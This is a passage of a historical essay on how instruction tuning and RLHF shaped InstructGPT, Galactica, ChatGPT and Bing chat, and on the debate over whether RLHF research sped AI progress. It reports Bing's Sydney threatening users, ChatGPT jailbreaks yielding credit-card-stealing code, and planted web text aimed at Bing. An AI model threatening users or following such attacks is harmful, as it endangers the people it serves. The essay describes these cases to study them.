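It is hard to compare a win rate of 85% with a few extra points on a reading test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Take a model trained with an amount of compute C and improve it with some technique. Then estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to perform equally well without the technique. The gain is

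C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much as five times the training compute would have.

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often could only give a lower bound on the gain from a technique. If a small model with the technique beats a large one without it, the gain is at least the ratio of their training compute. Every size of GPT-3 was trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. The largest version took about 130 times as much compute as the smallest, and about 30 times as much as the 6-billion-parameter version.

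The gain in instruction following was estimated in two steps. Training on demonstrations increased contractors' preference for the model over GPT-3 with worked examples by more than a 30-fold increase in size did. RLHF then increased that preference by more than a 130-fold increase in size did. Multiplying 30 by 130 gives an estimated total gain of more than 3,900.

Contractors preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which supports a gain of more than 130-fold. Nobody has observed a 3,900-fold gain. Testing that would require training a plain GPT-3 with about 5 trillion parameters and seeing whether contractors liked it as much as the smallest InstructGPT. A gain that large requires the two gains to multiply in full, and Davidson and colleagues suspected that combined techniques usually bring diminishing returns. They also called the 3,900 figure overly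 optimistic because human preference is what RLHF optimises.

On many other benchmarks they found little or no gain. The exceptions were TruthfulQA and two summarisation tasks, where the smallest InstructGPT again beat the largest GPT-3, for a gain of more than 130. These exceptions are weaker than they appear:

- The TruthfulQA advantage is largest with the automatic judge, which exaggerated it.
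- In the full results that Ouyang and colleagues published, all twelve models have identical scores on the two summarisation tasks, so one set is probably a copying mistake.
- GPT-3's summarisation score did not rise at all between 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. Where extra compute hardly helps, even a small improvement counts as an enormous gain, a problem that Davidson and colleagues warned about.

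The same calculation can also produce large losses. On DROP without worked examples, the largest InstructGPT scored 15.2, below the smallest GPT-3's 17.7. By this measure, the training cancelled out a 130-fold increase in compute. A compute-equivalent gain describes one technique on one task, so the figure of 3,900 does not measure how much InstructGPT advanced AI overall.

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models.

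### What the small training budget proves

OpenAI bases its claim that this training "unlocks" existing abilities on how little compute it used. Fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for demonstrations and 60 for reinforcement learning with pretraining text, together about 1.8% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion calculations per second, sustained for a day.)

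Davidson and colleagues put the cost at only about 0.31%. They estimated it by counting tokens, assuming that every example was 2,048 tokens long:

| Part of the training | Tokens | Share of GPT-3's 300 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 demonstrations, 16 times each | 426 million | 0.14% |
| 256,000 replies in reinforcement learning | 524 million | 0.17% |
| Eight pretraining passages per reply | 4.2 billion | 1.4% |

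Their total includes only the first two rows. Adding the pretraining passages, at the same assumed length, brings it to about 1.7%, close to OpenAI's figure. So most of the compute in OpenAI's figure went into keeping the model from forgetting things, and the part that could have taught it something new was even smaller than OpenAI suggested.

A small amount of training compute still does not prove that a model learned nothing new. A model could learn the one-page rules of an invented board game from very little training, but the rules would be new to it. Davidson and colleagues estimated that teaching GPT-3 to operate a web browser took about 0.01% of its pretraining compute. This is an imperfect counterexample because the browser then did part of the work, but using it was still a new skill.

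The amount of human data is a better guide than compute to how much InstructGPT's training could teach the model, because computers can process the same examples many times. The demonstrations contained roughly 600,000 tokens, or one for every 500,000 in pretraining. Nine replies can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so each ranking carries about 18 bits of information, and even with ties all 33,000 rankings would fit into less than 100 kilobytes. This is too little data to teach a model French, chemistry and programming, but plenty to teach a general rule such as "when someone makes a request, carry it out".

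InstructGPT's behaviour outside English fits this picture. When the researchers asked in French for a story about a frog travelling back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 suggested more story ideas in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. It must have learned French in pretraining, since almost all of the later training was in English. Given a similar request in Swedish, it wrote a story mostly in English but sometimes used the Swedish word for frog, "groda". The researchers chose these prompts to illustrate the behaviour and did not measure how often it occurred.

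It is harder to tell whether GPT-3 already had the general rule, but the contest for the best worked examples provides a rough test. InstructGPT's win rate was 85% over plain GPT-3 and 71% over GPT-3 with the worked examples, which are leads of about 1.7 and 0.9 on the scale that reward models use. If preferences fit such a scale, adding the same worked examples to every prompt closed about half the gap without any training, so that half was latent in GPT-3. Win rates can't show whether training added the other half or whether it was also latent and the two-hour search was too short to find it.

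## November 2022 to March 2023: chat assistants reach the public

By the autumn of 2022, OpenAI's customers had been using InstructGPT models by default for months, but few people outside the software business had noticed. OpenAI expected revenue of just under $30 million for the year, according to documents seen by Kahn (2023, *The inside story of ChatGPT*). Then, within three months, Meta, OpenAI and Microsoft each released a language model to the public. Meta withdrew its model after three days, OpenAI's spread faster than almost any product before it, and Microsoft's produced threats against some of its users. Because the companies had tuned their models differently, the launches form a rough natural experiment that may show what tuning contributed.

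### Galactica

*Galactica* (Taylor, Kardas and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's language model for scientists, which had 120 billion parameters and was trained on 106 billion tokens, most of them from 48 million scientific papers. The team mixed task prompts, such as questions with their answers, into the pretraining text and used neither instruction tuning nor RLHF. The prompts made up about 0.3% of the tokens. The team suspected that smaller models contain a good deal of knowledge about the world but have been trained on too few examples of tasks to apply it. They considered instruction tuning a useful next step.

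The model was strong for its time. It correctly produced 68% of 434 well-known equations when prompted for them, compared with 49% for the GPT-3 model that OpenAI was then selling. On competition mathematics problems, it scored 20.4%, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, a Google model more than four times its size.

Getting at these abilities was harder, because much of what Galactica could do was latent. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, Lambert recalled that an ordinary request for a poem about a sad goldfish didn't work, but the same request written as a document heading worked very well. Taylor, Galactica's lead researcher, added that the model solved about 48% of a set of school mathematics problems with one attempt at each, but 98% with a hundred attempts at each, only one of which had to be right.

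Meta opened a public demo of Galactica on 15 November 2022. The model produced plausible falsehoods, some of them offensive, and Meta took the demo down on 17 November after an outcry (VentureBeat, 2023). The Conversation noted that the code remained available to anyone. Galactica also invented citations, partly, according to Taylor, because the team had made the demo's word choices more random to improve its prose, which made its references less accurate.

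Taylor later admitted, in a statement that Willison (2023) reposted, that an overstretched team of eight had released "a base model without checks". The demo carried four disclaimers about invented facts. Meta's team released it partly to find out what scientists would ask, which would have been useful for instruction tuning and RLHF. OpenAI had been collecting that kind of data from its customers since 2021.

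### ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 on a free web page, as what it called a research preview. It started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series that had finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). Contractors wrote conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had rewritten as dialogue. It then applied RLHF as it had for InstructGPT, except that contractors ranked replies taken from conversations with the chatbot.

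The launch post compares InstructGPT's and ChatGPT's responses to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the US in 2015. InstructGPT accepted the premise and wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that Columbus died in 1506, then imagined the visit anyway. OpenAI picked the example, so it is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT caught such mistakes.

Few people at OpenAI expected ChatGPT to be a hit. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Kahn that early testers had not been sure what to talk to the chatbot about. OpenAI then tried building specialist chatbots, but lacked the data for them and returned to the general one almost as a last resort. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, recalled on a company podcast (OpenAI, 2025) that Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, asked ChatGPT ten hard questions the night before the launch and found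 perhaps five of the answers acceptable. A million people tried ChatGPT in its first five days. Some employees had bet on the total for the first week, and their highest guess was 100,000, according to an account that Willison quoted.

### Bing chat

Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023. It said the chatbot ran on a new OpenAI model that was "more powerful than ChatGPT" and customised for search. The chatbot could search the web and use the results in its replies. People had to join a waiting list to use it. Five weeks later, Microsoft confirmed that the model was an early version of GPT-4, Fortune (2023) reported. Microsoft's launch post did not explain how the model was tuned.

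Users soon published conversations in which the chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney, turned hostile. After finding out that Marvin von Hagen had posted its confidential rules on Twitter, Sydney replied that its rules were more important than not harming him, in an exchange reprinted in thezvi's *AI #1*. GeekWire reported that Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, was too unsettled to sleep after a conversation with it. The safety researcher Evan Hubinger collected many such cases in *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* and thought they were definitely worse than what people had got out of ChatGPT by deliberately defeating its safeguards.

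Most users probably saw nothing like this. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, reported that 71% of users' ratings were positive. It attributed the problems to sessions of 15 or more questions, which could confuse the model, and to the model's tendency to copy the user's tone. Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day. It later allowed six exchanges per conversation and added a choice of tones, from "Precise" to "Creative".

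On 25 March one user added a note to *A Fascinating Chat with New Bing* (2023), a blog post from February, reporting that Bing now broke off and asked to change the subject when questioned about its own reasoning, which it had discussed freely in February. In May, Microsoft (2023) removed the waiting list for Bing.

### What differed between the launches

| | Galactica | ChatGPT | Bing chat |
|---|---|---|---|
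| Pretrained model | 120 billion parameters, mostly scientific text | GPT-3.5 | early GPT-4 |
| Tuning | none after pretraining | written conversations, then RLHF | not disclosed |
| What users saw | a text generator for science | a general chatbot | a chatbot with web search |
| Access | free and open | free and open | free, with a waiting list |
| Company's reputation at stake | high | low | high |

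The launches differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of tuning. Galactica's users wanted correct references, and an invented reference does more damage in a scientific paper than in casual conversation. Bing's chatbot read web pages during conversations, and some users tried to plant text on pages it would read. By February 2023, many people had also practised on ChatGPT and came to Bing looking for ways to break it.

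Taylor doubted that RLHF would have saved Galactica. In the interview with Lambert, Taylor argued that people still associated Meta with the 2016 US election and that a company with less baggage was always going to start the boom. Joelle Pineau, a research executive at Meta, told VentureBeat that Galactica made things up less often than other models, but that people had expected a finished product. They may be right, since ChatGPT also made things up and succeeded. But both worked at Meta and had reason to blame the public's reaction rather than the model.

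Tuning did make some visible difference. VentureBeat's reporter, who was Jewish, had been dismayed by antisemitic output from Galactica. On ChatGPT's first day, the reporter asked it whether it knew any antisemitic jokes and was happy to find that it had guardrails. A chatbot has to pass that kind of test if a company wants to keep it online, and scores on mathematics problems don't measure whether it will.

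### The jump in use and investment

Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached about 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after launch. They could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster. They based the estimate on web traffic data, which showed about 13 million visitors a day in January, more than twice as many as in December. An outside estimate like this could be well off, but by November 2023 OpenAI was reporting 100 million weekly users.

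Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, remembered wondering on the first day whether the dashboard was broken. On the third day, Turley still expected interest to die off. OpenAI ran out of specialised chips and database connections, and the site went down so often that engineers added a page with a poem about being down. Demand in those first weeks was therefore probably higher than the user count.

Google's search business suddenly looked vulnerable, and the company reportedly declared a "code red". In January Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI of as much as $10 billion, and investors competed to buy employees' shares at a reported valuation of $29 billion. OpenAI forecast revenue of $200 million for 2023 and $1 billion for 2024. Kahn also reports that Microsoft had already invested $3 billion in OpenAI, so its interest in the company predated ChatGPT. Safety researchers soon disagreed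 about how much of the new money ChatGPT had brought into the field, and how much that had sped up AI.

### Why ChatGPT succeeded

The people who built ChatGPT did not think it was much more capable than what OpenAI already sold. Heaven (2023) interviewed four of them for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* in MIT Technology Review. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, said that ChatGPT's raw abilities on standard benchmarks did not "differ substantially" from those of earlier models, but that it was easier to use and better at inferring what people wanted. Leike pointed out that the same basic models had been available to developers for almost a year. Liam Fedus said that OpenAI had used a tuning method similar to InstructGPT's and added some conversational data, which turned out to help a lot.

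Andrew Mayne, who worked at OpenAI at the time, gave a similar account while hosting the company's podcast. He remembered that the evaluations looked the same as before and that the new interface meant people "didn't have to prompt as much". His guests, Turley and Chen, did not disagree. Turley said the product was going to be called "Chat with GPT-3.5" until roughly the night before launch, a name for a new way to use an existing model.

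These accounts make it unlikely that a sudden gain in knowledge or reasoning caused the jump. They also fit OpenAI's later finding that RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average exam score. But benchmarks usually score answers to questions in a fixed format, not whether someone who has never written a prompt gets something useful after three exchanges. We would expect flat benchmark scores and rapidly growing use if tuning had made latent abilities usable, but also if the web page alone had caused the growth.

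One way to separate the causes is to look for each of them without the others:

- **The base model.** Developers had been building on GPT-3.5 models for months without anything like this response. Earlier chatbots had the chat window but much weaker models, and they flopped, so a good base model was probably necessary.
- **Instruction tuning and human feedback.** InstructGPT had both, but its users were mostly developers, and use did not explode.
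- **Free public access.** Galactica had this too. Taylor remembered a startling number of people trying it, but many of them could not get it to do what they wanted, or got it to do things Meta did not want.
- **Conversation.** ChatGPT let people correct a disappointing answer by replying to it. A user of InstructGPT had to work out what was wrong with the prompt and write a better one.

ChatGPT was the first of these products to combine a strong model, training for conversation and a free page open to everyone. None of the three was enough alone, and together they may well have attracted far more users than they would have separately. If so, no calculation can assign each one a share of the 100 million users.

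Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in early 2023 about how much RLHF had contributed to ChatGPT's impact. Christiano thought it had made only a modest difference. OpenAI had sold one GPT-3.5 model tuned only on good examples and a later one trained with RLHF. In the side-by-side comparisons he had seen, the later model was better, but not dramatically. Three other things seemed more important to him. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly to its users, while earlier models were meant for developers. Anyone could easily try it. Most people had also missed the progress since GPT-3, or had never realised how good GPT-3 was, so they discovered several years of improvement at once. Christiano expected that a version trained only to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

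Habryka believed that such a version would have been much harder to build, because imitation alone requires someone to write enough good conversations to cover every situation in which the model might go wrong. With RLHF, a developer can discourage a bad reply whenever the model produces one. Habryka thought this mattered most for stopping a chatbot from saying controversial things, which had been the biggest problem with earlier chatbots. Another participant suggested that RLHF might improve good replies only slightly but prevent many more bad ones, and that companies decide whether to release a product largely based on the bad ones.

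GPT-3.5 was a considerably better base model than GPT-3, as Christiano replied to Habryka, so Habryka was wrong to start from the premise that RLHF was about the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. But alignment is still part of the explanation, even given Christiano's list, because training a model to act as a conversational assistant is alignment in the sense that the InstructGPT team used, with or without RLHF. Leike made the same point to Heaven, describing ChatGPT as a version of a system OpenAI had had for a while and as one "more aligned with what humans want to do with it".

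Taylor, who had no stake in RLHF's reputation, told Lambert that the chat interface was a big part of ChatGPT's success but not the only cause. When Heaven asked Leike about the chatbot's popularity, Leike said the team didn't know what was driving it but would love to find out.

### Whether Sydney settles the argument

Sydney seemed to offer the missing test because it had a chat window, a stronger base model than ChatGPT's and, perhaps, no RLHF. People on LessWrong were guessing at the time that Microsoft, in a hurry, had skipped RLHF and tuned an early GPT-4 only on sample dialogues. Their evidence was Sydney's style, especially its habit of repeating itself, which is common in base models and rare in models trained with RLHF.

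Habryka concluded that Microsoft had used the next best technique after RLHF and ended up with something "economically unviable". On this view, Microsoft's product was embarrassing because it lacked RLHF. Habryka predicted that Microsoft would have to use RLHF to fix it, and offered to bet that more supervised training alone would leave failures far worse than ChatGPT's.

Christiano accepted the guess about Sydney's training but not the conclusion. He pointed out that Sydney repeated itself more than OpenAI's earlier supervised model did, and more than LaMDA, a Google chatbot that also had no RLHF. He argued that if other developers had avoided the problem without RLHF, Microsoft had probably just done the supervised training badly. Habryka thought this plausible but remained sceptical.

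Later events partly supported each of them. In early March the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing said that the new tone settings used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", so RLHF was part of the product by then, as Habryka had predicted. But Microsoft's first repair was to limit the length of conversations, which requires no training. It also never withdrew the chatbot, and most users seemed to like it, so "unviable" was too strong. Sydney is good evidence that hasty tuning can spoil a very capable model. But Microsoft apparently did not try careful supervised tuning on the same model, so the episode does not show that such tuning was commercially inadequate.

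Sydney weakens one argument for treating RLHF as a minor improvement. Comparisons on ordinary requests measure average quality, but a company's reputation depends on the worst replies that determined users can provoke. Two models could be nearly equal in average quality and still differ greatly in their worst replies.

### Safety work after release

OpenAI did not treat ChatGPT as a new risk. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy there, told Heaven that GPT-3.5 was already in public use and that it also produced all of ChatGPT's unwanted outputs. Schulman said the test was whether ChatGPT was more factual and safer than models already available, and OpenAI's limited evaluations suggested it was slightly better on both counts. This reasoning leaves out how many people would read the model's answers. False answers can do more harm when the users are tens of millions of people, many of them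 students, than when they are a few thousand developers who can check the answers. According to the account Willison quoted, many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice the launch.

The team worried most about invented facts, and OpenAI explained in its launch post why they were hard to prevent. During reinforcement learning, there was no source of truth to check replies against. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Demonstrations could also mislead the model. The right reply depends on what the model knows, but contractors wrote from their own knowledge, so the model could learn to give confident, made-up answers to questions it couldn't answer.

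The programming site Stack Overflow soon blocked answers written with ChatGPT because they often looked right but were wrong, as Tech Monitor reported. OpenAI's first update to ChatGPT, on 15 December, made it less likely to refuse to answer, at a time when users were finding ways around its other refusals. OpenAI said its updates of 9 and 30 January would improve factuality, but the release notes quoted in Windows Central's *ChatGPT just got an update that makes its responses more accurate* (2023) include no measurements.

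ChatGPT had learned those refusals from contractors' preferences, and Agarwal admitted that people could quite easily write prompts that got around them. Users obtained malicious code for stealing credit card numbers, for example. OpenAI had known before the launch that such "jailbreaks" were possible, since its staff and outside groups had spent time trying to break the model. After the launch, it added successful attacks to the training data and had one chatbot generate attacks on another, so that the second could learn to resist them. Leike expected this training to make jailbreaking much harder but was not sure it would ever stop it completely.

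OpenAI and Microsoft both defended releasing first and fixing problems later. Microsoft wrote that nobody could build such a product solely in a laboratory. Its own post gives some support for this, because Microsoft had not fully foreseen that people would use a search engine for company and entertainment. However, a two-hour conversation is an ordinary test, and Microsoft could have run many of them before the launch. Its first fix, a limit of five exchanges per conversation, also ended harmless long conversations along with the hostile ones.

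To repair a model after release, the developer must also keep control of it. When Meta released its next language model, Llama, in February 2023, it made researchers apply for access. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said this was because of the reaction to Galactica. A week later someone posted a link to the model's weights (its parameters) on the forum 4chan. OpenAI and Microsoft could change their chatbots overnight, but Meta could not update or withdraw the copies people had downloaded.

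## 2022 to 2023: the dispute over whether human-feedback research sped AI up

Christiano (2023) defended his past work on RLHF at OpenAI in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. Habryka challenged the defence in the comments. Both worried that powerful AI could be catastrophic, so both saw speeding up its arrival as a downside. They disagreed about what would have happened, and when, if safety researchers had not worked on RLHF.

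### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano was sure that somebody would have developed RLHF sooner or later. OpenAI's safety researchers worked on it before it was commercially valuable, and he thought commercial researchers would have taken it up once it was. His example was Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success, Christiano expected that he would have done RLHF or something equally good. Christiano thought that in the most likely world without RLHF, cruder methods worked just as well. He also argued that because safety researchers are a small fraction of the people working on AI and are not trying to speed it up, their accidental contribution should be small unless the details of a case show otherwise.

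Habryka thought the details of this case did show otherwise. He put the gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT at a year and a half (it was closer to two and a half). In that time, he said, the only other capabilities-focused lab to build its own RLHF system was Anthropic, which hardly counted because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He did not find Schulman a convincing counterexample either, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would remove a barrier to commercial use. Habryka recalled that before ChatGPT, Christiano had doubted that RLHF would have such a large commercial effect, because otherwise more commercially minded researchers would already be working on it. If Habryka remembered this correctly, companies were slower to spot a valuable technique than Christiano had assumed.

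The research record partly supports each side. Other teams had independently developed instruction tuning and learning from human ratings, but none of them went on to build a general assistant. By July 2023, RLHF was a key part of training GPT-4, Claude, Google's Bard and a Meta model, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). So Google and Meta could implement RLHF quickly once they wanted it. But they already had OpenAI's published method and ChatGPT's success to guide them, so we can't tell how long they would have taken to see its value on their own.

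Another participant put a dilemma to Christiano: if others would have done RLHF anyway, his work made no difference, and if they would not have, it did harm. Christiano answered that doing things sooner is the main effect that anyone has in most of science and engineering. His answer is right, but it also limits what replaceability can prove. Suppose the research brought RLHF forward by T months, and each of those months did an amount b of good for safety and an amount c of harm. The net effect is

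T(b − c).

A small T makes the total small but cannot change its sign. If RLHF was easy to replace, the early research did little harm and little good. Habryka complained that people applied this reasoning inconsistently. Some who played down RLHF's commercial effect had also told him that their work mattered because nobody else was likely to do it.

### From ten billion dollars to weeks

Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Christiano at first found this totally unreasonable. He thought OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest, the decisions of Google's leaders, GPT-3 and better chips had also helped cause that investment, and that crediting each of them the way Habryka credited ChatGPT would add up to far more than the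 investment being explained.

Part of this disagreement was a misunderstanding about the total. Habryka was counting all AI investment in 2023, which he put at $200 billion to $500 billion, including $100 billion to $400 billion inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. $10 billion is 5% of the lower total and 2% of the higher one. Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that.

Habryka also checked the figure another way. He guessed that AI investment varies by about 50% from year to year and that half of this depends on how well products do. That leaves $50 billion to $125 billion for products to explain, and ChatGPT would have to account for 8% to 20% of it. Christiano then withdrew part of his own objection, because it is the squares of independent effects that add up. A hundred independent causes worth $10 billion each produce a typical variation of

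√(100 × 10²) = 100,

or $100 billion, and not the $1,000 billion that simple addition gives. So many things can each have been worth $10 billion.

Another participant doubted that the totals were so high. If four big companies spent $50 billion each, and each employee cost $300,000 in salary and $600,000 in equipment, each company would have about 55,000 people working on AI, out of a workforce of 100,000 to 200,000. This person guessed that the big companies spent $50 billion together. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups gives $150 billion, and ChatGPT's $10 billion would be nearly 7% of that. A smaller total therefore supports Christiano's position only if the $10 billion estimate is lowered too.

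The two of them then estimated how much sooner extra spending would lead to AI as capable as people. If progress were proportional to spending, 2% to 5% more spending for one year would bring its arrival forward by 1 to 2.6 weeks. Extra spending usually speeds progress up by less than that, and Christiano guessed under a week for a one-year increase and one to two weeks for a general increase. All things considered, he thought skipping the ChatGPT release would have slowed AI by one to four weeks.

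Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, mostly because, unlike Christiano, he assumed that much of the $10 billion would go directly into building general AI, and that this money would speed it up three to five times as much as the average dollar spent on AI. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives 3 to 10 weeks. The rest came from further investment that the first money would attract, and from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies far worse. Neither had data for the multiplier or for that small chance, and these two guesses account for nearly all of the gap between their estimates.

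| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's addition to AI investment | 2–5% | 2–5% |
| Speed-up from the ChatGPT release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| RLHF's share of ChatGPT's impact | small | at least half |
| Speed-up from RLHF through ChatGPT | a small part of 1–4 weeks | at least 4–8 weeks |

The last row follows from the two above it and depends on the separate disagreement about whether a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have done nearly as well.

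Christiano separately estimated the effect of his own work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. In a footnote he added long after publishing the post, he "wildly" guessed that this work had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and had brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. The estimate covers early language-model training as well as RLHF. He thought the best argument that safety researchers had done harm concerned their part in training language models rather than their work on RLHF.

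Besides the weeks of speedup, Habryka was worried because ChatGPT had drawn in Google and Microsoft, which he considered less careful than the existing AI laboratories and more able to resist regulation. Another commenter replied that big companies often welcome rules that small competitors cannot afford to follow, and that sudden breakthroughs might make the public more willing to support regulation.

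### When delay creates an overhang

Christiano doubted that avoiding RLHF would have helped, even if it had slowed AI. He thought people would have kept underestimating what models could do, then found out more suddenly. He compared the strategy to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes hurt more and the public turns against them.

How far a delay slows AI progress, and how far it builds an overhang (a larger jump in capability at release), depends on how much progress needs public use. Suppose developers keep a type of model from the public for 12 months, and a share f of progress depends on the revenue and excitement that public use brings. Progress continues at 1 − f of its normal speed, so the delay sets it back 12f months. When the public finally gets a model, it is 12(1 − f) months of normal progress ahead of the one held back. If f is a quarter, the delay sets progress back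 three months and makes the jump nine months larger, and if f is three quarters, those two figures swap.

In 2018 language models earned almost nothing, so f was close to zero and delaying their use would have slowed progress very little. Since 2023, revenue and investment made in the hope of more revenue have paid for much of the research, so a delay now would slow progress more and surprise people less. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for the years when he was working on RLHF than for the years after ChatGPT.

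This simple model assumes that progress returns to its normal speed after the delay. Christiano expected progress to be faster than normal, because companies that have been spending little can increase their spending quickly. He would prefer the first AI able to transform society to cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a world already spending $10 billion has less room for a sudden increase. Investors can supply money within months, but progress also depends on chip factories and power plants, which take years to build. If investing later means building them later, much of the delay is permanent.

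Christiano believed that most effective safety work would happen once researchers had systems much closer to being dangerous, so a month gained then would be worth more than a month gained in 2018. That depends on developers using the later months well. In a discussion in December 2022, he expected 5% to 50% of AI investment to go to alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, expected 1% to 5% and doubted that much of it would fund useful work. If Alfour was right, there is less reason to give up time early on to gain time later.

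### Studying failures and steering the field

In favour of RLHF, Christiano argued that safety researchers learn more from a working system than from arguing about an imaginary one. With RLHF they can deliberately train a model under an overseer too weak to judge it, see whether it learns to mislead the overseer, and test remedies. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) similarly said that earlier work on RLHF had been necessary for the company's work on debate, automated attacks to find bad behaviour, and Constitutional AI, which replaces some human feedback with a model's own judgements. Anthropic was about to profit from RLHF, but the claim is believable because Constitutional AI reuses most of the same techniques.

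Christiano himself raised the best objection: most of the follow-up work went poorly on GPT-3 and started working only with later models. He had expected debate and similar methods to give interesting results with Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on methods suited to small models. In the formula above, b may have been close to zero for most of the months that the early research gained.

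Another defence of human-feedback research doesn't depend on the formula, because it concerns which method companies adopted as well as when. Some safety researchers had worried that laboratories would train powerful AI entirely on automated rewards, such as winning games or proving theorems, and hope that it turned out helpful. They wanted to move laboratories towards human feedback, which at least relates to what people want. Christiano also preferred RLHF to the improvised fixes companies might otherwise have used, because RLHF lets developers change the reward.

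Critics replied that RLHF lets a company remove the visible signs of a problem without fixing its cause, while the model gets better at predicting what people will approve of. Christiano thought companies would have hidden such problems by other means anyway. Safety researchers did steer the field away from automated rewards for a time, since all the leading chatbots of 2023 used human feedback. But developers have since put great effort into reasoning models, which they train largely with automated rewards, on problems whose answers a computer can check.

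### Claude and ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began deploying Claude in early 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. In a podcast interview transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had feared that a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build such systems safely. He called this a "one-time overhang", because only Anthropic and a couple of other companies could see how powerful the models were. He thought the world had "probably gained a few months" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI.

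Amodei had sounded less certain two years earlier. *Inside Anthropic*, Perrigo's 2024 profile for TIME, quotes him as saying he suspected the delay was right but that it was "not totally clear-cut". The race began anyway, about three months after the decision, and waiting probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. ChatGPT also alerted regulators to dangers he had worried about for years, so delaying the race also meant delaying that warning.

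A company that holds a model back gains less time if its rivals find out about it. According to a June 2026 Reuters report carried by Inside Retail and based on four people familiar with the matter, OpenAI had at one point considered launching a chat assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023. By the same account, OpenAI heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot in mid-November 2022, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff to get a competing product ready as fast as possible. They released ChatGPT two weeks later.

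If this account is right, Anthropic delayed the first public release of a chatbot like ChatGPT by perhaps three months when it chose not to release Claude in the summer of 2022. But building Claude may have brought that release forward by about three and a half months, because without the rumours about Claude, OpenAI might have waited until March 2023 to release ChatGPT.

OpenAI drew the opposite lesson from the worry about overhangs. In February 2023, Altman publicly argued for releasing a series of gradually stronger systems, so that people and governments would have time to adapt and developers could learn from mistakes while the stakes were low. He also thought it safer to start early and move slowly than to start late and move fast, partly because less unused computing power would build up.

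This case for gradual release requires small steps with enough time between them to learn something. ChatGPT fits it partly by accident. If it had launched in March, the public would have met a capable chatbot and GPT-4 on the same day, so the early release split that jump in two. But GPT-4 followed only fifteen weeks later, and OpenAI had timed ChatGPT's release to get ahead of a rival. Although Christiano had doubts about delay, he said it was reasonable to consider the release a "really destructive decision".

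### What later events settle

The March plan gives the best available check on the two estimates. If the realistic alternative to ChatGPT was a similar product fifteen weeks later, the release is unlikely to have brought powerful AI forward by much more than fifteen weeks. Christiano's estimate requires 7% to 27% of that shift to have carried through to AI progress as a whole, while Habryka's requires 53% to 107%. The upper half of Habryka's range now looks too high, since OpenAI had GPT-4 well under way before the public had shown any interest. The lower half is still possible. OpenAI had only considered the March date, and it might have slipped.

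The growth in investment does not help settle the dispute. By June 2026 OpenAI was hoping to go public at around $1 trillion, more than thirty times its reported valuation in January 2023. Compared with that growth, $10 billion looks like a modest guess for ChatGPT's effect, but a chatbot launched in March 2023 instead would presumably have attracted most of the same money. Habryka's estimate of RLHF's own effect depends on how the public would have received ChatGPT without it, and no one has found that out.

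The overhang persisted after people could use the models. Amodei said on the podcast Cheeky Pint that there was still "a huge overhang" in every area between what models could do and how people were using them, which he attributed to friction in adopting them.

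## 2023 to 2026: does post-training reveal abilities or create them?

How much credit or blame alignment techniques deserve for useful AI depends partly on whether they gave language models new abilities or brought out abilities learned in pretraining. OpenAI used the word "unlock" for what it did to GPT-3, which assumes that the abilities were already there. Most of the evidence from 2023 supports that assumption for chatbots. Since 2025 the argument has mainly been about models trained to reason, and the answer for them depends heavily on how researchers measure ability.

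### A thousand examples

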